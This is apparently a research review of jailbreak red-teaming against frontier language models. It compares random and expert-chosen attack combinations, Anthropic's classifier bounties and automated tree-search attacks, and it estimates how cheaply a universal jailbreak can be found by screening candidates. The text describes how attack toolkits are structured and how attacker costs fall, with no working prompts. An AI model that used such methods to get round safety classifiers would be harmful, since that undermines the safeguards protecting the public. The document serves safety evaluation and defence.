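None of the comparisons between people and programs gave both sides the same time, money, access and number of attempts. The fairer comparisons in the table are between programs. Timm and colleagues removed one of the largest remaining differences by giving an expert and a random generator the same set of techniques.

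| Comparison | Equal attempts? | Equal time and money? | Equal access? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: experts and six automated attacks | No | No, only people had a time limit | No, only people could converse | Conversations exposed weaknesses that single messages missed |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*: contestants and one search | No | No | No, the search saw filter scores | A crowd can find attacks that a single run misses |
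| Mulla and colleagues: users with and without automation | No | No | Yes | People who automated solved more puzzles, for whatever reason |
| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-Red and contestants | No | No | No, GPT-Red saw more | A trained attacker can far exceed a crowd's average |
| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 | Yes | No, training cost extra | Yes | Training raises success for the same number of tests |
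| Burzyński and colleagues: gradual and direct practice | Yes, when tested | Not in preparing the target | No, one method needed altered targets | A small attacker can learn to beat a larger target |
| Wen and colleagues: learned and random order | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Remembering what worked raises success for the same limit on attempts |

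## The same techniques combined at random or by an expert

In a July 2026 study, Timm and colleagues had a random generator and an experienced red-teamer at FAR.AI build attacks from the same toolkit against the same models, so the main difference was the method of choosing which techniques to combine.

### How the test worked

The toolkit has 67 techniques. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, usually by placing it inside some other task. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona for the model, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer. Each attack uses one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one change of form and at most one follow-up message. These rules allow more than 100 million combinations, too many to test them all.

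The generator produced 1,000 combinations and the expert red-teamer wrote 500. Both sets had to cover the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't concentrate on the ones they expected to work best. The expert also didn't tailor their set to any particular model or subject. They could probably have done better with the same toolkit and fewer restrictions.

The researchers wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests ask for technical information that is harmful in itself, and the other half state a harmful purpose openly. Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 2.16 million attempts for four models. Timm and colleagues instead used three stages, and applied them separately to each combination, model and domain:

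1. Try the combination on eight requests, and continue if at least four succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72, and call it a universal jailbreak if at least 54 (75%) succeed.

The first stage took 240,000 attempts, about a ninth of the full number. It discards few good combinations. A combination that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 10% has a 0.5% chance.

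### What each search found

The table counts a combination as a find if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random finds (of 1,000) | Expert finds (of 500) | Random hit rate | Expert hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1.8% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The expert's hit rate was 12 times the generator's on Grok 4.5 and 26 times on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luck can't explain gaps this large, because even if the generator's true rate on Grok were 8%, the generator would average only 40 finds in 500 tries.

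These ratios probably exaggerate how much better the expert's typical combination was, because a universal jailbreak needs a high success rate. Suppose the success rates of random combinations follow a bell curve with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About 1% of them are then above 75%. If the expert's combinations average 60% with the same spread, about 23% are above 75%. In this example, the expert's typical combination works twice as often, but the expert would find universal jailbreaks more than 18 times as often.

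A modest advantage per technique could become a larger one when an expert combines several. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave suggested that an expert might pick three techniques that are each 20% more effective than the alternatives. If the effects multiply, the combination works about 73% more often. Gleave also said the expert would have common sense about which techniques complement each other and which only repeat the same idea.

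The random results reflect some of what the expert knew. For each technique, Timm and colleagues compared the random combinations that included it with those that didn't. The five techniques that the expert favored most relative to the random generator all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out made little difference or lowered it. A program could learn these effects from the first few hundred random attempts and then favor the better techniques, much as Wen and colleagues' program learned which technique to try first. The random search on Grok cost about $3,700 in total, so this part of the expert's skill may be cheap to replace. Timm and colleagues didn't test such a program, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between random search and the expert it would close.

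The answer may depend on how the expert's set was made, and FAR.AI has given two accounts of this. According to the written study, the red-teamer specified all 500 combinations by hand. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the team asked an expert which methods were likely to work and made those more likely to appear. If Gleave's account is accurate, most of the advantage came from a list of good techniques, which the expert could write down and give to a program. Hand-picked combinations could also reflect the expert's sense of how techniques work together, which is harder to pass on.

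### Whether the expert found different weaknesses

The expert succeeded in mostly the same places as the generator. For the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten model-domain pairs by average success rate, once for each search. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that expertise "sharpens attacks on the same weak points" and doesn't uncover a different kind of weakness.

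The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two broad differences could produce most of it. Suppose both searches did worst in biology, and did better on Grok than on Gemini in each of the other four domains, as the cost estimates suggest for random search. The correlation would then average about 0.87 even if, within each model, the order of those four domains under one search were unrelated to their order under the other.

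Biology seems to have been much better defended than the other domains. When the researchers sent plain requests with no jailbreak, Google's system blocked almost all of the biology requests before the model could answer, but hardly any in the other domains. SpaceXAI's system blocked just over 80% of the biology requests. Gleave said that all the developers had started with biology and so had more time to improve their safeguards there. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5.

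This pattern may not last. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported in November 2026 that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the newer Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards on chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance on biological weapons. These figures don't show the large gap between the two domains that FAR.AI found in the older model. Gray Swan uses different attacks and a different measure, so the figures also don't show whether Google's safeguards have improved overall.

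The correlation also shows where attacks succeeded, not how. Two people could break the same model in the same domain by exploiting unrelated flaws, and their success rates would still correlate. To show that the flaws were the same, researchers would need to check whether fixing the flaws found by random search also stopped the expert's attacks.

Most of the random finds were universal in only one domain, whereas many more of the expert's were universal in three or more. Gleave attributes this to a human talent for recognizing general patterns, but it could also be because the expert's combinations were stronger. A combination that averages 90% in one domain can do worse in the next and still pass, while one that averages 76% will often fall short.

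### What the toolkit left out

The expert could choose techniques from the fixed toolkit but couldn't invent new ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much invention helps, and invention may be the most important factor against a strong defense. Neither search broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI's own testers can find universal jailbreaks in models like these, though it takes them weeks. The expert probably failed in this test more because of the limited toolkit than because expertise doesn't help.

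Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the model responds and changes the next attempt. They did so because of the cost of running a separate search against each model. They even fixed the follow-up messages in advance, so the expert couldn't use any skill at reading a refusal, and the random side couldn't use the kind of feedback that made GPT-Red effective. Adding feedback could favor either side. Gleave said that a strong approach combines social engineering, to get past most of the safeguards, with an adaptive search, to make the result reliable.

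The random generator also used techniques that experts had developed, so the hit rates measure only what expert selection adds once those techniques are available, not the full value of expertise.

All of the expert results come from one person. A 95% confidence interval for the 77% runs from about 73% to 80%, but it accounts only for chance variation in which 500 combinations this person wrote, not for differences between experts. This expert worked for the organization that built the toolkit and could draw on what it had learned from earlier tests of AI models. A skilled outsider who had never seen these techniques might do much worse. Some of the apparent skill also comes from past search effort, which isn't included in the count of 500.

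In a larger version of the test, ten experts and ten beginners could each choose 500 combinations without seeing any results. The test could also include a program that had learned from the random search. The spread among the experts would show whether this red-teamer was typical, and the beginners' results would show how much of the advantage comes from common sense.

### How the judge's mistakes affect the count

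Three automated evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, decided which answers counted as successes. One assessed whether the answer complied, another whether it was relevant, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three, but none of them checked whether it was correct.

To validate this judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers by hand. The judge agreed with them on 89% and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. These figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy because the team rechecked only the 84 answers on which the judge and the first label disagreed, and changed 18 labels in the judge's favor. Rechecking the other 516 might have revealed cases where both were wrong.

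False alarms are unlikely to have created many universal jailbreaks. If a combination never worked, a false alarm rate of 2.3% would produce one or two apparent successes out of 72, far short of the 54 (75%) required. Missed successes matter more. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every combination, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%, and those with true rates just above 75% would nearly all fail. If the random combinations were more often close to that threshold than the expert's, the judge's mistakes would have exaggerated the expert's advantage.

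The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked every time would score 67% on average and usually fail the test. They can't have been, since the expert's ten biology finds for Grok 4.3 passed. But the misses could explain part of the shortage of biology finds under both searches. They could also have raised the correlation between the two success rates, because they lower both in the same domain.

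### How the cost estimate works

Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker who already has the toolkit would spend on finding one universal jailbreak by random search. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt is what the model's owner charges for processing the text.

The attempts per candidate depend on the screen of eight requests, because only candidates that pass it go on to the full test of 103. If a share *s* of candidates pass, the average number of attempts per candidate is:

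8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

With *s* = 10%, this comes to 17.5 attempts, compared with 103 for an attacker who fully tests everything.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample size calculation. A sample of that size is enough for a test that passes candidates with a true success rate of 75% only 5% of the time and those with a true rate of 85% at least 80% of the time. But that test needs a pass mark of about 82%, and the cost formula uses 75%. A candidate with a true rate of exactly 75% therefore passes more than a third of the time rather than 5%, which gives the attacker less certainty than the sample size implies.

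The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. If 50 out of 1,000 would pass, the attacker tries 20 on average.

The last factor raises the cost when the working jailbreaks resemble each other. For any two candidates, the researchers divide the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques common to the whole pool. If *n* equally strong jailbreaks all overlap with each other by a share *r*, the correction is:

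1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*

Ten jailbreaks that share no techniques give a factor of 1, so the cost doesn't change. The factor is 2.8 if each pair shares a fifth of its techniques, and 10 if all ten jailbreaks are the same.

This correction makes sense when measuring how exposed a model is, since a developer may be able to stop ten similar jailbreaks with one fix. It is less useful for measuring an attacker's effort. If 50 out of 1,000 candidates work, someone who tries them in random order will need about 20 tries on average to find one, however similar the 50 are.

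Which of Grok's domains looks weakest depends on the measure. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), identifies cyberattacks as the weakest, at $24 spent per find. The formula gives $206 for cyberattacks, the highest figure among the four domains in which random search succeeded. The most likely reason is that many cyberattack jailbreaks worked but most of them were similar.

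### What cheap screening saves

The next table gives the estimated cost of one universal jailbreak with and without the screen of eight requests.

| Model and domain | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 | $719 |
| Grok 4.5, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 |
| Grok 4.5, explosives | $164 | $925 |
| Grok 4.5, cyberattacks | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical | $307 | $3,300 |
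| Gemini 3.1 Pro, radiological and nuclear | $393 | $2,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, explosives | $316 | $1,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyberattacks | $581 | $6,200 |

The formula gives only a lower bound of $14,200 for biology on these two models and for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Screening cuts the cost by a factor of between 5 and 11. It usually saves more on Gemini, where a larger share of candidates fail, so an attacker without a screen spends more on failures for each success. A screen of one request is enough for most of the saving. For the median domain on Grok, the estimate falls from $925 with no screen to $129 with a one-request screen, then rises to $323 with a screen of 30. A one-request screen rejects some good candidates by chance, but replacing them costs less than testing every bad one more carefully.

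Screening also reduces the expert's advantage, because much of that advantage comes from avoiding bad candidates, and a screen rejects those after a few attempts. As a simplified example, suppose that 6.3% of random candidates and 77% of the expert's candidates work, and that each failure takes eight attempts and each success takes 103. Random search then needs about 222 attempts to find and confirm one jailbreak, and the expert needs about 105. Without a screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts, and the totals would be about 1,635 and 134. Screening therefore cuts the expert's advantage from a factor of 12 to a factor of two. With the hit rates for Gemini, the factor falls from 26 to about five.

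An attacker who wants only one jailbreak for a weakly defended model therefore has little reason to pay an expert to select techniques. Random search on Grok cost an average of $58 per jailbreak found. If an expert charged $100 an hour, they would have to choose the combinations in less than 35 minutes to save the attacker any money. A developer who wants hundreds of working examples to train its filters on could spread the expert's fee over all of them, and would also get more jailbreaks that work across several domains. But because the expert relied on the same favored techniques throughout, the 385 jailbreaks found on Grok may contain far fewer separate ideas.

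## Heavily defended models and what an unsuccessful search shows

FAR.AI's expert had a larger advantage over random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Grok 4.5, which was easier to break, so skill may count for more as defenses improve. But neither the expert nor random search broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't be extended to the models that matter most. Much of the other evidence about such models comes from long searches that also found little. A search can fail because the model has no weakness of the kind sought, because the weakness is rare, or because nobody thought of the right approach.

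### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic reported two large tests of its constitutional classifiers. The first was a private bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and paid out $95,000. None of the 113 submitted jailbreaks worked on all ten questions, though nine worked on more than six.

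The prototype refused about 44% of normal traffic, which made it too strict for ordinary use. The most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some asked a vaguer, more innocent question, and others got answers so long that they happened to include enough of the expected details. One person's apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software bug that let the model continue briefly after the filter flagged its answer.

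The second test was the public challenge of February 2025, in which participants spent about 3,700 hours. All four winners, including the one with a universal jailbreak, succeeded in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. Anthropic points out that these attackers had two advantages over real ones. They could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have updated them in response to the attacks it saw.

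The two results are closer than they seem. If a universal jailbreak turned up once every 3,700 hours on average, a search of 4,720 hours would still find none 28% of the time.

In January 2026 Anthropic published results for four versions of the system, again tested by paid red-teamers. There were eight questions this time, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000.

| Version | Attempts | Jailbreaks that worked on six or more questions | Universal jailbreaks |
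|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version had the lowest rate of finds per attempt, but red-teamers also made the fewest attempts on it. If it had been no stronger than the first version, they would have found about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 32% chance of finding none. The final version may well be much stronger, but this test is weak evidence of that.

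The third version provides better evidence about skill. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, although Anthropic notes that they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic doesn't give their hours, so it's unclear how much of their success came from extra effort, but they evidently had something that the bounty participants' attempts lacked.

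### What an hour of expert time measures

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another, released six months later. The team had broken every model it tried, and that was still true when the institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* in 2026.

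Part of the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours arose because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing that attack. On the other hand, the team had six more months of experience when it tested the second model, and without it might have taken longer than seven hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and attributes the improvement mainly to the companies' investment in safeguards, not to the models becoming more intelligent.

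That investment varies by domain. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological weapons and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time experts need in one domain may therefore be a large overestimate for another.

Newer figures are scarce. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours in 2026. If so, the time experts need had not risen from hours to weeks for every leading model, although Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says his testers now need weeks for the best-defended ones.

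The four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's first version reported spending an average of 27 hours each, but that average leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. Red-teamers testing the final version made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, 695,000 attempts would have taken roughly 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 for each universal jailbreak. A company that hired one similar person for 27 hours would probably not find one.

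To make 114 attempts an hour, a person would have to send a message every 32 seconds. Some participants were presumably running programs, so an hour in these records can contain anything from a few careful messages to thousands of automated ones.

The expert results suggest that skill matters more once the easy flaws are gone. Skill seems to determine whether a long search has a realistic chance of success, but it doesn't replace effort. The outside experts who broke Anthropic's third version used automated tools, and the institute's experts went from needing minutes to needing hours.

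### Hundreds of harmful answers but no universal jailbreak

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first published in June 2026, seems to contradict all this. The study was automated, with no human expert taking part, and used an uncensored open model to attack Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In the revised version, the attack got 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 and 1,315 from Claude Opus 4.8. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed.

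The program used four published kinds of attack. The most successful was a tree search, which generates several versions of a prompt, checks the responses and develops the promising versions.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% |

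The figures for repeated rewriting cover only some of the categories. Fixed disguises did very badly despite about 47,000 attempts on each model, six times as many as the tree search had. A tree search counts as one attempt, though it can send many messages. Reacting to the model's responses worked far better than repeating fixed tricks, much as it did for the automated attackers that OpenAI tested. About half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, so it often didn't need to continue for long.

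Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model. The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Each of the 620 successes is one answer to one request, often obtained with a prompt written only for that request. FAR.AI counted a success only when one combination of techniques worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Even counted as a single technique, the whole tree search program worked on only 5% of requests.

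If every request has an independent 5% chance of working, a program that tries 7,826 requests will get about 390 harmful answers. The chance that eight particular requests all work is about one in 26 billion. The number of harmful answers also depends on how many requests the tester includes, so using twice as many similar requests would roughly double it even if the model stayed the same.

The two studies also covered different subjects, with many of Franco's requests concerning things like insults, misinformation or bad financial advice, and FAR.AI's concerning weapons and cyberattacks. Only six of Fable 5's 620 harmful answers fell under cybersecurity, the category where the two studies most clearly overlap.

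Which count matters depends on the harm. One answer may be enough for someone who wants a threatening letter. Building a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a person without training needs reliable help with most of them. In a simplified model from Anthropic, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with 20 steps, the chance of getting all 20 answers would then be about one in 27,000. The steps are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker could look up missing answers elsewhere, so the real protection is probably much weaker.

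Franco's counts have weaknesses too. The judges disagreed a good deal, with the strictest confirming 20% of the answers it saw and the most lenient 67%. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand. The judges saw only answers the program had flagged, so the study missed any success the program overlooked.

A later round of the study shows that a good result can quickly go out of date. For the two attacks that Franco used on all three models, the success rate was 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording worked 7.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, up from 0.4%. Franco used a newer attacking model in that round, which may explain some of the increase.

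The same confusion over what counts surrounds a June 2026 claim by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, that Fable 5's safeguards had been broken shortly after launch. HEAL Security reports that Anthropic had said outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours before the release. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company replied that the posted examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on June 15 that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic described the separate find that had led to the government's order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

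Pliny's claim remains disputed, and striking examples can't settle it because someone who tries hundreds of requests can publish only the few that worked. A fair test would apply one technique to a fixed list of questions in one domain and compare the answers with an unguarded model's.

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, from 0DIN, a company that sells tools for this kind of testing, reports that 130 attacks from its catalog of known attacks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The trend is encouraging, but 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early when Anthropic suspended access, so the last figure is a minimum.

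### What zero successes rule out

When a search finds nothing, the Good-Turing estimate of residual risk is zero, which is plainly too optimistic. A simple alternative is to ask how high the success rate could be without making the failure surprising. Setting the chance that *n* independent tries all fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the *rule of three*, a tester who has failed *n* times without a success can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,500 failures, that limit is 0.2%. If the true rate were higher, 1,500 tries would produce a success at least 95% of the time.

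FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations on Fable 5, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by its expert, and found no universal jailbreak. The 0.2% limit combines both searches, so it applies only to an attacker who mixes the two methods in the same proportion. For random search alone, the 1,000 failures put the success rate below 0.3%. For the expert's 500, the formula gives a limit of 0.6%, but it assumes independent tries, and one person's deliberate choices aren't really independent.

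The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so even with a limit of 0.3%, as many as 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. The automated judge could also have missed some. If the test detects only half of the universal jailbreaks it tries, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

Timm and colleagues use the 0.3% limit to estimate the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If at most three combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker has to try at least 334 on average. From the cost of testing that many, the researchers conclude with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that no universal jailbreak was found "below an estimated $14,000". That wording could suggest that one is available at that price, but the researchers found none.

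The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the success rate were exactly 0.3%, an attacker who spent a third of that amount would have about a 28% chance of success.

The dollar figure is also hard to reproduce. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5, where an attempt cost at most about nine cents. At that price, testing all 334 combinations on the full 103 requests would cost only about $3,100, and dropping bad combinations after eight requests would reduce that to a few hundred dollars. The published formula may leave out a step, but as it stands, the limit on the success rate is more trustworthy than the limit on the cost.

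A larger problem is that both limits, like a fuzzer's residual risk estimate, apply only to the search method used. The 1,000 failures provide no information about techniques outside the toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

FAR.AI's random and expert-chosen combinations produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any of the five domains, but the UK AI Security Institute reportedly found one within hours. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI ran its test, and the two organizations may define "universal" differently. But if the safeguards were similar, people using other methods succeeded within a working day where 1,500 combinations failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.5's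 successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that no combination in FAR.AI's main test broke.

### From failed searches to deterred attackers

Companies want to draw a stronger conclusion from failed searches, namely that real attackers will give up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through what a company would have to show. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs is for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In simplified form, the argument runs:

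1. Skilled, well-paid testers needed a great deal of time to get past the safeguards.
2. The testers' requests were representative of what a novice would need to ask.
3. Novices are less capable than the testers and have no better tools or information, so they would need at least as much time.
4. Most novices would give up before spending that much time.
5. If the safeguards get weaker after release, the company will notice and respond before the risk becomes too high.
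6. So the model adds only an acceptably small amount of risk.

The fourth premise needs numbers. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm in a year as:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who try, *D* is the average damage if one succeeds, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to work. Safeguards reduce the harm by making answers take longer to get. If a novice can use *Q* answers a day, getting *r* answers takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time that testers needed to get *r* answers past the safeguards.

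Suppose a project needs 60 answers and a novice can use two a day, so it takes 30 days. If safeguards add a day of jailbreaking per answer, the project takes 90 days. If 25% of novices would work for 30 days but only 2% for 90, the safeguards prevent 92% of the projects that novices would otherwise complete.

A universal jailbreak changes this, because the attacker has to find it only once. If finding it takes seven hours, getting the 60 answers takes just over 30 days, and the safeguards deter almost nobody. Seven hours is much longer than 10 minutes, but much shorter than the two weeks or more that Clymer and colleagues expect a serious attempt to last. A company with that result would have to argue that novices are far slower than experts, or that it would catch them while they searched. The $14,200 limit has the same problem, since it is less than half of the novice's budget.

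The third premise fails if novices can copy other people's attacks. The institute's experts needed only 10 minutes for one model because somebody had already published an attack, which a novice could also have found. To address this, Clymer and colleagues would let testers search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and would continue testing after release. That covers jailbreaks in circulation, provided the testers find them as quickly as attackers do.

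Testers can also share techniques, which makes their combined hours less informative. Suppose each of 20 experts has a 10% chance of success. If they work from different ideas, the chance that all 20 fail is only 12%, so a complete failure is good evidence of a strong defense. If they all rely on the same techniques and succeed or fail together, the chance is 90%, and the last 19 experts have added almost nothing. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend a varied red team that includes bounty participants as well as contractors. Readers can't tell from total hours how varied the team was.

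The public may also search for much longer than the testers did. By the rule of three, the 1,736 hours that red-teamers spent on Anthropic's final version rule out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people who each spent an hour on it after release could find as many as 17. Most would be curious rather than dangerous, but any one of them could publish a jailbreak. The fifth premise of the safety case is meant to address this, with a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. In an example simulation, the risk crossed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so the three-month figure only illustrates how a company might reason.

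New ideas are the hardest to allow for, because the hours already spent searching are weak evidence about them. In September 2025, a researcher who had built a prompt for generating examples of misbehaving AI wondered whether a criminal could reuse it. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes how the researcher turned it into a universal jailbreak for one model in two to three hours, and took about three days to confirm that it worked on three of four leading models. The two to three hours exclude the work on the original prompt, which was unrelated to jailbreaking. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, later reported a fully automated method that got past classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

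A company can still respond to a new idea once it learns about it. Public jailbreakers and bounty hunters announce what they find, but someone planning an attack has good reason to keep it secret, so the company depends on its monitoring to notice. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make for harms that take only a few requests or that an attacker could carry out within days. A response within a month would come too late to prevent those harms.

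## Dividing a red-teaming budget

A company that has searched for weeks without finding a universal jailbreak still has to decide how to spend next month's budget. It could buy more computing time, hire more experts, raise its bounty or repair weaknesses it already knows about. The number of flaws each option would find is a poor guide, because a flaw matters only if someone might use it to do harm, and finding it helps only if the company can act on it.

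### What a find is worth

The value of finding a flaw is roughly the harm that the company can prevent as a result:

value = *D* × *a* × *f*

Finding a flaw is worth *D* × *a* × *f*, where *D* is the damage if attackers use it, *a* is the chance that they find it, and *f* is the share of the harm that the company's response would prevent. Suppose a jailbreak that helps people write scam letters would cause $200,000 of damage. If attackers have a 90% chance of finding it and a fix would prevent 90% of the harm, finding it is worth $162,000. Suppose a second jailbreak, which helps people build a weapon, would cause $50 million of damage. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding it and a fix would prevent half the harm, finding it is worth $500,000. If the chance were 0.5% instead, finding it would be worth only $125,000, less than the first. Nobody can measure such small chances well. Rediscovery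 rates give a rough idea of them for ordinary software, but nobody has published comparable rates for jailbreaks.

How a company found a flaw is some evidence about *a*. If a $100 random search found a jailbreak, any attacker with the same tools can find it too. A jailbreak that took an expert three weeks to find may stay hidden for longer.

After the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that considers many of the same factors. It rates hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. Two criteria correspond roughly to *D*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and how many different hacking tasks it works for. The other two affect *a*: how easily someone can turn the technique into a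 working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Adding the scores is consistent with multiplying in the formula if each point stands for a fixed multiple of the risk, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

A jailbreak that lets attackers do nothing they couldn't do with existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score 0. A company therefore gains most by finding a jailbreak before other models match its own.

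The criterion for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique doesn't properly handle techniques that are confidential but easy to find. It gives the full score to a technique that is public or very easy to find, and zero to one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential. But if a confidential technique took only ten minutes to find, someone else will probably find it soon. To score it properly, reviewers need to know how long the search took and how many other people searched and failed.

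Reviewers can also raise the level if no quick fix exists, whereas in the formula, finding a flaw has no value if the company can't do anything about it. The two are compatible because the scale is for deciding how urgently to respond, and the formula is for deciding what to look for. A company that can't repair a flaw can often still restrict access or delay a release, so *f* is seldom zero.

Companies also have business reasons to look for some flaws. Anthropic called the Amazon find narrow but still had to take Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. A company that wants to avoid such losses may search for flaws that would alarm officials, even if others would do more harm. If officials used a shared scale, their concerns could match the potential harm more closely.

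### When to stop paying for each method

Suppose a company has a budget *B* to divide between automation and experts. If it spends *x* on automation, the total value of what it finds is *V*ₐ(*x*) + *V*ₑ(*B* − *x*), where *V*ₐ and *V*ₑ are the values that the two methods produce. Moving one more dollar to automation adds *V*ₐ′(*x*), the value of the last dollar spent there, and loses *V*ₑ′(*B* − *x*), the value of the last dollar spent on experts. The total is highest when moving a dollar either way would make no difference:

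*V*ₐ′(*x*) = *V*ₑ′(*B* − *x*)

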